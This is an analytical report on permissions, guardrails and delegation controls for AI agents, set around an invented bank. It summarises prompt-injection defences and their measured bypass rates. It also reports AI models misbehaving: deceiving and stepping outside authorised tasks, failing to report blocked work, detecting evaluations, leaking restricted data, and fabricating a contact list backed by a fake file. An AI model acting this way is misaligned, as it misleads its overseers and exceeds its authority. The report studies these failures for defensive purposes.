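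This is the best evidence here for IMDA's preference, though it has limits. The agent ran on a fairly small model that broke the rules often, so a stronger model would have less room to improve. The tests also count only violations of rules the researchers could express in code. Yu, Kim and Choi say their system does not cover policies about what an agent may say, so the bank would need something else to prevent unapproved investment advice.

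### Checks by another model

A model-based check can screen a customer's message before it reaches the agent, or the agent's answer or proposed action before it takes effect. This suits the investment-advice problem, because nobody can list every sentence that amounts to advice. However, the check is limited to the text it receives, and it can misjudge that text just as the agent can.

In one of Huyut's arrangements, a second copy of the same model reviewed every message and every action that would change something. Violations fell from 9.6% to 6.4%. Wrongly refused requests went from 1.6% to 1.4%, although Huyut had expected them to rise. The reviewer blocked at least one proposal in 14% of conversations, and the arrangement used about 1.8 times as much input text.

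The reviewer was much less useful where it was likely to make the same mistake as the agent. The agent went from handling 69% of disputed payments correctly to 88%, but stayed at 67% for loan withdrawals, probably because the reviewer also miscounted the days. A different model might catch more of these errors, but the bank would do better to use code for dates.

A ready-made safety filter is a poor substitute for a check designed around the approved use. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail against the professional rules of three US lawyers' organisations. The filter caught 18% to 30% of requests that broke the rules and wrongly flagged 2% to 11% of acceptable ones. An ordinary question can break a professional rule without containing anything a general filter would flag as harmful. The same is probably true of a polite request for investment advice.

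### Written instructions

Instructions are cheap and can cover anything an organisation can describe, including tone and topics. But they act only through the model's own behaviour.

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested whether instructions alone keep an agent on its subject. They gave 20 open-weight models the instructions for 21 single-purpose agents. Each agent received legitimate requests, plainly off-topic exam questions, and the same exam questions reworded to look relevant. These are some of the results in English:

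| Model | Legitimate requests accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73.3 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |

Adding text that pointed the model back to its instructions raised Llama-3.3's result by 41%. Lei and colleagues seem to go too far when they argue that an agent which answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control and may break more serious rules too. A bank agent that answers a chemistry question has wasted a little computing time, and it may follow its rules on refunds far more reliably. The results are better evidence that instructions are a weak way to limit topics when a user is determined to get round them. All these models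 are also more than a year old.

Adding rules makes full compliance harder. If an agent breaks each rule 5% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all of them in 77% of tasks with five rules and in 60% of tasks with ten. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), an early test of agents that operate websites, found a similar pattern. Agents built on GPT-4o completed 18.2% of tasks without breaking a policy, but only 7.1% when more than five policies applied.

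Instructions also work only if they reach the model. In another of Huyut's arrangements, the agent had to search for the relevant part of the bank's manual. The violation rate was 17.1% when the search missed that part and 10.3% when it found it. The bank should therefore put the limits of an approved use in the agent's instructions and leave only background material for the agent to look up.

Leading models still have some trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. Such decisions are a useful safeguard, but customers can't rely on them in place of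 their own limits.

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, the new model more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions, so prompt-layer controls can help even when they offer no guarantee. The model also showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated, which makes its good results somewhat weaker evidence of how it will behave at work.

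### Testing whether a boundary holds

A control that looks structural on a diagram may still depend on a model's judgment. City Developments Limited (CDL), a Singapore property company, has an internal chatbot that managers use to look up business data. Each account should give access only to the kinds of data its owner is entitled to see. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested this restriction with seven accounts and four data domains: property, finance, commercial and hospitality.

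According to IMDA, testers logged in with restricted accounts and gradually steered conversations towards data outside their permissions. For example, a user with access to property data asked about a hotel's quarterly revenue. The testers then compared the answers with those an authorised account received to see whether restricted information had leaked.

Knovel found that the chatbot generally refused direct requests, but in some longer conversations it confirmed or corrected restricted figures. CDL had designed the system to block unauthorised requests before it retrieved any data. This restriction probably depended partly on how a model interpreted the request, because a database that checked each account's permissions would give the same result however long the conversation had been. Knovel did not report how often the restriction failed.

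CDL fixed the problem, and a second round of tests confirmed the fix. But the chatbot had also begun refusing to explain how it reached its answers, although it had explained them properly before. This came to light only because Knovel repeated the legitimate requests in the retest along with the prohibited ones.

### The cost of refusing legitimate requests

An agent that refuses everything never breaks a rule, so a violation rate means little without the rate of wrongly refused requests. The two rates also need to be reported separately. Lei and colleagues combine them into one score, on which Mistral beats Qwen-3. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 messages, of which 970 are legitimate and 30 are plainly off-topic. At the rates in the table, Mistral would wrongly refuse about 260 of the legitimate messages and Qwen-3 about 9, while both would refuse essentially all the off-topic ones. Qwen-3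 is therefore clearly better for this bank, despite its lower score.

The acceptable balance depends on the use. A customer may be mildly annoyed if the agent wrongly declines to answer a question about opening hours, but could lose money if it wrongly declines to block a stolen card, so refusing is not always the safe choice. Huyut's scoring reflects this by counting a missing card block or a missing escalation to a supervisor as a failure.

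Before switching on a new rule, an organisation can estimate how many legitimate calls it would refuse. Yu, Kim and Choi ran their rules over records of conversations that the agent had completed successfully without the gate. One rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in those conversations, though it had passed all the earlier checks. The invented bank could run the same test on a month of correctly handled refunds at very little expense.

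Yu, Kim and Choi also tested their gate against prompt injection in simulated banking tasks, where it cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to zero. But even a well-designed rule can block legitimate work. When there was no attack, the agent completed 70.8% of tasks with the gate and 79.2% without it, though with only 16 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

One of the refused tasks was a customer's request to pay a bill. The gate allowed payments only to accounts that the customer had named or had paid before, and this account number appeared only in the bill. The gate could not distinguish it from an attacker's account number, which would also have appeared only in something the agent had read.

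## How can permissions adapt to the task without widening what was approved?

The gate that blocked payment of a customer's bill applied a fixed rule. An adaptive control could allow payment of the first bill from a new company, but the same flexibility could also allow payment of a forged bill. More generally, an agent that gains permissions as it works could end up with some that nobody approved.

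### Why fixed permissions fit agents badly

Most software gives each account a fixed set of permissions, assuming that one person with one job uses it. IMDA notes that authentication systems typically assume a single user and struggle when an agent acts for several users with different permissions. At the invented bank, a director and an intern might both ask for meeting summaries. If the agent's own account can open every transcript, the intern can learn what happened at a board meeting by asking for a summary. Restricting the account to what an intern may read would prevent this, but the director would get poor summaries.

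An agent's needs also change during a task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent only needs to find that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the agent then needs to read the inbox and send a Slack message. One of the emails it reads contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the permissions were fixed at the start, they would have to cover anything a to-do list might include, probably including sending email, for the agent to be able to finish.

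*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes least privilege as a scope that adjusts as the task evolves. It adds that an agent should get further access only through explicit authorisation, and should not inherit it from broad permissions assigned at deployment.

### Whose authority the agent is using

Software can apply the right person's permissions only if it can identify whom the agent is acting for. IMDA advises organisations to give each agent a unique identity that software can verify cryptographically, and to tie that identity to a supervising agent, a person or a department. It also advises them to record whether the agent is acting independently, on behalf of a named user or in another capacity.

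*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) similarly argues that an agent should not run through a shared account or permanently under a person's identity. It cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish human activity from that of AI agents. If an employee's login appears next to a confidential file in such an organisation's logs, nobody can be sure whether she or an agent opened it.

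IMDA also recommends that an agent's authority be narrow, non-transferable and limited to a period or session. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Under this rule, the intern can use the agent to open only the transcripts that she could open without it.

The rule needs some adjustment for refunds. A customer has no authority to pay herself a refund, so a bank that applied the rule literally would block use C. The agent pays refunds on the bank's behalf, but the customer's rights still determine whose fees the agent may look up and which account may receive the money.

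Authority can also expire. Terminal 3's payroll credential covers one pay cycle. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, propose much shorter leases, some of which expire after a single use. In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and create one issue (a logged task) in a named code repository. The lease permits one issue in that repository, whose name must come from the user's request. The PDFs may supply only the text of the issue. If hidden text in a PDF names a different repository, the software blocks the agent from creating an issue there. A rule that only gave the agent permission to create issues would allow it.

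Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from existing tests, and their checker accepted no unsafe ones. When they changed the checker to trust every source equally, it accepted 94% of the events it should have refused. This is good evidence that the origin of each value matters. But the team has not yet measured how the system performs against live attacks from start to finish, or against attackers who adapt to it.

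### Permissions as an intersection

An agent's *effective permissions* are the actions it can actually take at a given moment. One safe way to calculate them is to keep only the actions that appear in all four of these sets:

effective permissions = organisation's limits ∩ use case's limits ∩ user's rights ∩ current task's policy

The symbol ∩ means intersection, or what the sets have in common. The organisation's limits set the agent's maximum permissions, and the use case's limits come from the approval the owner signed. Rights differ between users, but the bank sets them in advance. Only the task's policy is written anew for each request.

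Suppose an employee asks for a summary of Tuesday's project meeting (use A). The task's policy covers Tuesday's transcript, last week's notes and one message to the people invited:

| Action | Organisation | Use A | Employee | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Tuesday's transcript | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read last week's notes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Send the summary to invitees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
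| Read the transcript of another meeting she attended | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read the transcript of a board meeting | Yes | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Email the summary to a supplier | Yes | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| Refund a customer's fee | Yes | No | No | No | Refused |

Now suppose a customer complains that the bank charged her a $35 fee twice (use C). The task's policy lets the agent read her fee history and refund that fee once:

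| Action | Organisation | Use C | Customer | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read her fee history | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Refund the duplicate $35 fee to her account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Refund a separate $150 fee on her account | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read another customer's fee history | Yes | No | No | No | Refused |
| Refund a $500 charge on her account | No | No | Yes | No | Refused |
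| Search internal documents | No | No | No | No | Refused |

The bank could add a fifth set, such as a policy that tightens when a session looks fraudulent. This policy could block legitimate work, but it can't grant the agent anything new, because any action allowed by all five sets is also allowed by the original four. Even if an attacker took over the model that writes the policy and made the policy allow everything, the agent would have the same permissions as before.

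The argument covers only adding a policy, but in practice the task's policy also changes as the agent works. It might first allow the agent only to read the fee history and later allow it to issue the $35 refund. The refund was already within the other three sets, so the agent is still inside what the bank approved, but it can do more than before. The bank has to decide whether a task's policy may expand in this way, and who can authorize the change.

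The result also depends on the software picking the right permission sets and checking every action against all of them. If it applied use C's limits to a conversation that belongs under use B, the agent could make a refund that use B doesn't allow. The organisation's ceiling and the customer's own rights would still apply, so the agent couldn't refund $500 or open another customer's account.

### Harm that every layer allows

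Intersecting the four sets doesn't block a harmful action that all four allow. Every layer may allow the refund even if the bank charged the $35 fee correctly and the customer says otherwise. Sending the invitees a summary that misreports who agreed to what would also break no rule. Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that stay within least privilege, such as tricking a shopping agent into choosing the attacker's product from several valid options.

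Harm can also build up over several permitted actions. Ten $200 refunds each stay within the cap but together cost the bank $2,000. To prevent this, at least one layer has to take account of what the agent has already done.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) also points out that software may permit a call even when the evidence for it is out of date. For example, an employee might refund the fee by hand while the agent is still using the fee history it read earlier.

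Training can make an agent less inclined to use authority it doesn't need. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model this way and reduced its rate of excess-authority events by 6.99 percentage points. They say such training complements permission gates but does not replace them.

### Who writes the task's policy

The bank's staff don't have time to write a policy for every request, so researchers have mostly used a language model to write them. The hard part is deciding what that model may read. A policy based only on the user's request can't account for actions that a document will turn out to require, but if the model also reads the document, an attacker's text can influence the policy.

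In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) describe Conseca, a system in which a model writes a policy without seeing untrusted text. The model sees only the user's request and information that the developer has chosen to trust, such as email addresses and file names. It gives a reason for each rule, and ordinary software enforces the policy. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the policy might let the agent send messages only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and bar it from deleting anything.

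Tsai and Bagdasarian, who work at Google, tried Conseca on 20 office tasks and averaged the results over five trials:

| Policy | Tasks completed | Stopped inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 of 20 | No |
| Fixed and permissive (everything except deletion) | 12.2 of 20 | No |
| Fixed and restrictive (no changes at all) | 0.0 of 20 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 of 20 | Yes |

The inappropriate action was following an instruction in an inbox message to forward security emails. Conseca allowed this only when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The result is encouraging, but the fixed policies were weak comparisons. Every task required some change to a file or mailbox, so the restrictive policy was bound to score zero. A fairer comparison would have used a fixed policy written for each kind of job, like the bank's approved uses.

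Progent instead lets the model read what the agent finds. The model writes an initial policy from the user's request, then proposes updates as results arrive. A solver (a program that can prove whether one set of rules allows everything another does) compares each update with the current policy. Updates that only remove permissions take effect automatically, while any that add one need approval. In the example of Alice's list, reading the inbox and posting to Slack would need approval, but limiting Slack messages to the user's own account would not.

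On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted attacks, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent still completed about as many tasks. Shi and colleagues got this result even though they automatically approved every proposed expansion, but only 6% of updates were expansions. The initial policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, and human review of the policies reduced it to zero.

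Progent also lets an organisation set generic policies that stay the same for every task. The software checks each call against these first and uses the task's policy only if they neither allow nor forbid the call, so the result isn't the intersection of the generic and task policies. The task's policy can't restore a call that the generic policies forbid, but it can allow one that they don't mention. The combined permissions can therefore exceed what the generic policies allow, although Shi and colleagues state that they never do. A bank using Progent would need to explicitly forbid everything outside its ceiling. It should also be careful with generic permissions, since a call that the generic policies allow is never checked against the task's policy.

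An attacker could also get an expansion of permissions approved. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this as a weakness of Progent's updates, and *Trident* (2026) measured it in tests of its own system.

Trident comes closest to the intersection design. An administrator writes a root policy that neither the agent nor the user can change. Before the agent reads any untrusted data, a model uses the user's request, the root policy and the list of tools to write a ceiling on permissions for the current task and a narrower starting policy. Software then checks that the starting policy stays within the ceiling and that the ceiling stays within the root policy. A user can later approve a single call that exceeds the ceiling, but nobody can approve one that exceeds the root policy.

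The starting policy can still grow through templates the administrator wrote in advance. In one example, a user asks the agent to handle a caterer's emailed invoice. The template permits one payment of up to $5,000 to an account that the software must take from the company's own vendor records. The email can influence which vendor the agent looks up, but a forged line with new bank details can't change where the money goes. This would also solve the problem of the unpaid bill if the vendor is already on file. The amount is less secure because no trusted record contains it. If an attacker changed the invoice to $4,900, the template would permit the payment.

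*Trident* compares several systems on 45 tasks, 43 of which leave part of the plan to text that may contain an attack. One of them, CaMeL, writes its whole plan before it reads any outside data. Another, FIDES, labels data by how far the agent can trust it, and here asks the user when its rules would block a call. These are the results when every system ran on GPT-4.1:

| System | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded despite a careful reviewer |
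|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% | 68.1% (nothing to review) |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0% |
| Progent | 35.4% | 11.9% |
| FIDES, with approvals | 36.6% | 0% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 0% |

The careful reviewer is hypothetical and rejects every request that names the attacker's target. Attacks on Progent could get past this reviewer, probably because approving an update means approving a rule, and a rule that permits payments in general covers the attacker's account without naming it. When the reviewer instead approved everything, 7.0% to 41.8% of attacks on Progent succeeded, depending on the model, compared with 3.4% to 4.8% for Trident. It seems better to ask people to approve specific actions than changes to the rules.

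Trident's results warrant some caution because the team that built it also wrote the tasks, and one of the four styles of attack was aimed at systems that update their policies. The team chose older models because newer ones resist many of these attacks unaided. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed more tasks under attack than Trident (75.2% against 64.4%), though FIDES asked for approval more often. Without attacks, Trident completed 60.7% of tasks on GPT-4.1, compared with about 86% for the undefended agent.

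*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests the intersection idea directly with a much simpler system. The system grants a permission only if the department's ceiling includes it, a small classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no rule bans it in combination with the others. Noyan tested it on 100 written requests from an invented company with 15 possible permissions, and measured exposure by counting riskier permissions more heavily. Compared with granting everything, the department ceilings removed 27.9% of this weighted exposure, and adding the classifier increased the reduction to 84.4%.

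A system that granted no permissions would score 100% on that measure. In Noyan's test, the classifier withheld at least one needed permission in 23% of tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable classifier should do this in fewer than 10% of tasks, and no version that also met the precision target came close to that limit.

### CodeBuddy's settings in practice

Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy adapts permissions without having a model write a policy for each task. Whether an action needs approval depends on its type, and users and organisations can change the defaults for each project. For outside tools, CodeBuddy follows separate rules on whether to allow a call, refuse it or ask the user, and it requires a trust check the first time it connects to a new tool server.

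In CodeBuddy, permission to edit files expires when the session ends, but approval for a command can last for the whole project, so the agent may still run that command weeks later. CodeBuddy can require fresh approval for suspicious commands, which partly compensates for this. It also explains complicated commands in plain language. For a database backup, it tells the user where the copy will go and that the original won't change.

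An organisation could turn this into an intersection by setting the loosest permissions allowed for each project and letting developers choose only stricter ones. Otherwise, a developer tired of approval requests could relax the settings on a project that holds live passwords. Tencent published no figures on how often users loosen the defaults or how many harmful commands the agent has stopped, so CodeBuddy is evidence that such settings can work in a real product, but not that they are safe.

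### The case against adaptive controls

Adaptive controls are harder to audit. The bank's auditor can read three approvals in an afternoon, but 2,000 refunds a day would produce 2,000 task policies. Tsai and Bagdasarian call generated policies "less auditable". Conseca gives a reason for every rule, but somebody still has to check that the reason matches the rule. The intersection reduces this problem, because the auditor can work out the worst case from the fixed limits alone. But if those limits are loose, the task policies provide most of the protection and the auditor can't ignore them.

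There is fairly strong evidence that adaptive controls also depend on reading the context correctly. Noyan's classifier often withheld permissions that tasks needed, and injected text led Progent to propose permissions that helped the attacker. *Trust Is Not a Score* cites a study in which leading models both left out necessary permissions and granted unused or sensitive ones. An organisation can't fix both errors just by making the model stricter or more lenient.

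The evidence for drift is weaker. Noyan warns that a classifier's balance between granting and refusing can shift without the deploying organisation's knowledge when an outside company updates the model behind it. This is plausible, and one reason to prefer a small classifier that the organisation runs itself and can freeze. But none of these studies followed a system over months, so nobody has shown how large the shift would be.

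### The case against fixed controls

Fixed controls tend to grant too much because they have to cover everything a role might need. In Noyan's test, department ceilings left 72% of the weighted exposure in place. Conseca's permissive fixed policy allowed the agent to forward security emails when the user had only asked it to sort them.

They also block legitimate work. CaMeL let no attacks through in *Trident*'s tests, but on GPT-4.1 it finished fewer than 10% of tasks, largely because it couldn't revise its plan after reading a document. Noyan found a similar problem with bans on combinations of permissions. Applying these bans to everything a department was allowed to do blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in engineering, 22% in security and 31% in data analysis. Only one of the 57 blocked tasks needed both permissions in the banned pair. Noyan suggests enforcing such bans only when an agent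 that has used one permission tries to use the other, but this is untested.

Many say that people work around controls that get in their way. An employee whose agent can't read last week's notes might paste them into a personal chatbot, or persuade an administrator to give the agent a broader role. Tsai and Bagdasarian cite research on mobile phones in which users granted too many permissions so they could use an app. The same probably happens with agents, but none of these experiments included employees doing their ordinary work.

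Fixed outer limits are worth keeping even though they made little difference in some of these results, because their main value comes when something else fails. If an attacker deceives the classifier or a user approves the wrong request, the outer limit determines how bad the result can be. In one of *Trident*'s tests, one of 909 attacks on one model succeeded because the root policy let any task open any web page without approval. The measured effects were small elsewhere. Adding the department ceiling to Noyan's classifier removed only another 0.2% of the exposure, by taking away permissions that two tasks needed. When *Trident* replaced its hand-written root policies with generic ones, the share of tasks completed under attack fell only from 54.2% to 52.5%.

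The bank has to choose between a fixed policy for each approved use and an adaptive policy for each task, but none of these studies compares the two. The benefit of adapting probably depends on how much more a use permits than a single task needs. If the refund tool accepts only the identifier of a recorded fee, a task policy can do little more than specify which fee. For meeting summaries, a task policy could narrow access from the hundreds of transcripts an employee may read to the two the summary needs. The bank could start with meeting summaries and have the software spend a month logging what the policy would have refused before it blocks anything.

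## What tier applies when agents pass work to one another?

The right tier for a job depends partly on where its output goes. Limiting the meeting agent to two transcripts controls what it reads, but not what happens to its summary. If another agent acts on the summary, a mistake in a low-tier job can cause harm in a high-tier one.

### Three ways to connect agents

IMDA describes three simple designs that organisations can combine when building systems of several agents. In a *sequential* design, each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. In a *supervisor* design, one agent coordinates specialised agents and calls them as it would call tools. In a *swarm*, agents work at the same time and hand tasks to one another when needed.

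The design affects how easily a reviewer can trace a mistake. A sequential workflow has a fixed route, so the reviewer can list in advance every agent that will use a summary. If a supervisor misreads a request, every specialist may receive the wrong task and probably won't notice, because specialists generally can't see the whole job. In a swarm, the agents choose the route as they work, so the reviewer has to assume any agent's output could reach any other.

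Agents can also pass work to the wrong recipient. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, ran simulated company workflows 1,158 times, using ten models in each of five scenarios. In one scenario, the agents had to choose a contract reviewer, and in 149 of 240 runs they bypassed the one with access to the necessary policy evidence. All ten models made this mistake. The team built the scenarios to expose such failures, so the rates don't show how often they happen in real companies.

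Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups for *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government. They found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in mid-2026. Customer-facing systems more often had a router that passed each query, with its full context, to one specialist agent. Coding tools were an exception, because they already created worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel.

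### When a meeting summary decides a refund

Suppose that at a weekly meeting of the invented bank's billing team, a manager says she would favour refunding a $30 fee that 4,000 customers paid in March, but nobody makes a decision. The summary agent lists the refund as agreed. This is a minor error if only the people at the meeting read the summary, since one of them will probably correct it.

Suppose the refund agent reads these summaries to learn which fees it may refund. A mistake in a summary could lead it to pay out $120,000 without ever exceeding its $200 cap. The summary agent has the same tools, data and instructions as before, but its mistakes are now much more expensive.

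Ma and colleagues tested a similar chain. In one run, a finance manager personally leaned toward supporting an 18% discount, but the pricing committee had not approved it. A later summary left out that caveat, an agent recorded the request as "reviewed" in the customer database, and the final email told the customer that the discount was approved. Across 150 runs, 38 final emails misstated whether anyone had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

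A cautious bank could give each workflow the highest tier of any action that its outputs can reach without an independent check. Every agent that feeds the workflow would get the same tier. The billing summary would be high-tier because it can lead directly to a payment.

Liu and colleagues' TrustX is stricter and gives a system of several agents the highest tier of any agent in it. They reason that one agent's risks can easily spread to the others. The European Commission's draft guidelines also assess linked agents together. In *Designing Decision Rights for Agentic AI*, Subbarayalu suggests a temporary version of the highest-tier rule for agents connected to older systems. These agents should get the highest risk level in the chain until somebody has mapped and validated the chain.

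To count as independent, a check has to use evidence that the earlier agents couldn't have changed. A second model that read only the faulty summary would have no basis for rejecting it. Software could confirm from the bank's ledger that a customer paid the March fee, but that wouldn't show that the bank had decided to refund it. To confirm that decision, the software would need a list of refundable fees maintained by the head of payments.

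### The rule applied to four agents

Suppose the bank splits its work among four agents. A search agent finds past notes for the summary agent. The summary agent sends its summaries to employees and to the refund agent. An enquiry agent answers customers and passes refund requests to the refund agent, which pays the refunds.

The bank could put a check at the entrance to the refund agent. Other agents could send it only a customer identifier and a fee identifier. Software would then confirm the customer's login, find the fee in the ledger, and look for either a duplicate charge or an entry on the head of payments' list. The tiers would change as follows:

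| Agent | Tier on its own | Tier without the check | Tier with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Low | High | Low |
| Summary | Low | High | Low |
| Enquiry | Medium | High | Medium |
| Refund | High | High | High |

Without the check, even the search agent is high-tier, because an old note it finds could end up in a summary and lead to a refund. The check prevents a false statement in a summary from authorising a payment, but the refund agent stays in the high tier because it still makes payments.

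Taking the highest tier can also understate the risk. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that agents together can carry out an action that none could carry out alone. If the bank let the enquiry agent call the search agent, internal documents could reach a customer, even though one agent only reads documents and the other only sends replies. The bank's ceiling already bans document search in conversations with the public. The bank has to apply that ban to the whole chain of agents and rate a leak as a possible action of the workflow.

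### Keeping the high tier from spreading

The rule assigns too high a tier to agents that serve many workflows. If the summary agent writes 200 summaries a week and the refund agent reads one of them, the other 199 would also get the controls for refunds, and the bank would again be applying one set of strict rules to every job.

It could instead assign the tier to each workflow, so that only the billing summary is high-tier. This works only if the agent keeps its memory for that workflow separate. Otherwise, an error from any other meeting could end up in the billing summary.

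Shared storage can make an error persist. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a digital environment. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a plausible name, which the other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. The agents came from different companies, so using different models didn't prevent the problem.

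Separate memory also protects confidential information. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models leaked private details in roughly 40% of summaries of meetings with several parties, even with explicit privacy instructions. They recommend giving the agent a separate context for each task and each person it acts for, with only the information it may pass on.

Typed messages, which have fixed fields and permitted values, limit what one agent can send another. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a chatbot asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney without specifying the departure airport or cabin class. If the request is in plain text, the booking agent guesses both and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city, but it asks for the missing information if the request is a form with those two fields empty.

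The bank could similarly require every summary to label a refund as "discussed", "proposed" or "approved", with the name of whoever approved it. But a form can contain a wrong value. In the discount scenario, Ma and colleagues found that the decision's status most often first changed in the customer database's status field. In the first round, 3 of 146 deal summaries misstated this status, compared with 43 of 150 database entries. A typed message should therefore link to evidence that software or a person can check.

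Checks between stages can catch some of these errors. Wrong information appeared during a handoff in 96 cases, and the discount workflow corrected it in 60 of them before it reached the customer. After the team repaired the workflow, 3 of 20 new runs still gave the wrong status, but 20 runs are too few to show whether the repair helped.

*Beyond Autonomy* (2026) instead proposes changing the tier during operation. If a worker agent selects a tool that can change data during a lightly controlled task, the task moves to a stricter tier. Only the coordinating agent can lower the tier, and only after the risk has been resolved. This would catch a summary agent that tried to pay a refund. It wouldn't catch a mistake in the billing summary, because the refund agent selects the payment tool after the summary agent has made the mistake.

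*Recursive Governance* (2026) keeps each agent's tier fixed and quarantines an agent only when an upstream failure spreads to it. This avoids putting every connected agent in the high tier, but the bank has to detect the failure in time. Quarantine would probably work better alongside the check on refunds than in place of it.

### Passing authority to another agent

*Delegation* is one agent handing a task, and possibly permissions, to another. A sub-agent shouldn't receive more authority than the agent that called it, because otherwise an agent could get around its own limits by creating a more powerful helper. It should usually receive much less. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a sub-agent that only summarises and so should not inherit permission to change data. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends passing on only the permissions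 the sub-task requires.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) turns this into a test that software can run. Each agent has a grant specifying its purpose, the types of data it may use, the operations it may perform, where it may send results and how many more times the task can be delegated. The grant it gives a sub-agent must be no broader than its own and must allow fewer further delegations. For example, an agent that may send its summary of a confidential contract only to the user can let a sub-agent format the summary and return it to that user. If the sub-agent's grant also allowed it to send the text to an outside web address, the software would reject the grant before the sub-agent received any work.

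Subbarayalu applies the same principle to authority levels. An agent at level 3 can't delegate a level 4 payment, and software outside the agents enforces this limit.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that delegation can't increase authority if every step only narrows the original grant and software verifies each step. In practice, this requires a credential that states the actual limits instead of just naming a role, and software that can evaluate those limits. Agents that share a budget must also reserve their part of it before spending, so that two of them can't spend the same money.

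That last condition would apply if the bank created five refund agents with a $200 cap each, since together they could pay one customer $1,000. Ma and colleagues tested this problem with five service agents, each able to compensate the same customer within its own limit. Their combined payments exceeded the company's shared cap in 47 of 60 runs, although the agents could look up earlier payments. After a repair to the workflow, none of 20 new runs exceeded the cap. The bank's payment software should keep one running total for each customer.

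A specialist agent may have its own authority, so narrowing the caller's grant doesn't solve every delegation problem. The enquiry agent has no payment tool, but it can ask the refund agent to use one. If the refund agent treats the request itself as permission, a low-privilege agent has caused a high-privilege action. Security researchers call this the *confused deputy* problem. Banning all such requests would prevent it, but would also block legitimate handoffs from a customer enquiry to a refund.

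A better design carries the original requester's identity and rights through every handoff. The bank would then calculate the refund agent's effective permissions using the customer's rights, whichever agent passed on the request. It would also recheck those permissions before each payment, in case they had changed since the conversation began.

The evidence for this is fairly good. In another of Ma and colleagues' scenarios, a relay agent passed questions to a specialist with wider access to data. Restricted information reached an unauthorised requester in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but it never did. The relay forwarded 70 of the specialist's 73 disclosures, so it offered little protection.

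The team then changed the workflow to carry the requester's permissions through the delegation. None of 20 new runs leaked restricted information, and all 20 still produced a response to the task. The improvement is large, although 20 runs are too few to rule out a leak rate as high as 14%.

An agent's authority should also end when its job ends. If somebody shuts down a supervising agent, its sub-agents may keep running unsupervised. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown apply to all sub-agents, and that each have a time limit in case the shutdown signal fails.

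### How errors add up

Suppose a refund goes through five stages, each of which stays within its approved scope 99% of the time. If their failures are independent, all five stay in scope about 95% of the time (0.99⁵). With 2,000 refunds a day, about 98 would have at least one stage go out of scope, compared with 20 if there were only one stage.

The failures probably aren't independent. Agents built on the same model are likely to misread the same unusual request, and agents that share context may all rely on the same false statement. This alone doesn't make the 95% figure too optimistic, provided that each stage really stays in scope 99% of the time. The workflow would then stay in scope 99% of the time if all five stages failed on exactly the same refunds, and 95% of the time if no two stages ever failed on the same refund. Any other pattern falls between these two.

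But a stage that scores 99% when tested alone on clean inputs may do much worse when it receives another agent's mistake. The bank should therefore measure each stage inside the complete workflow.

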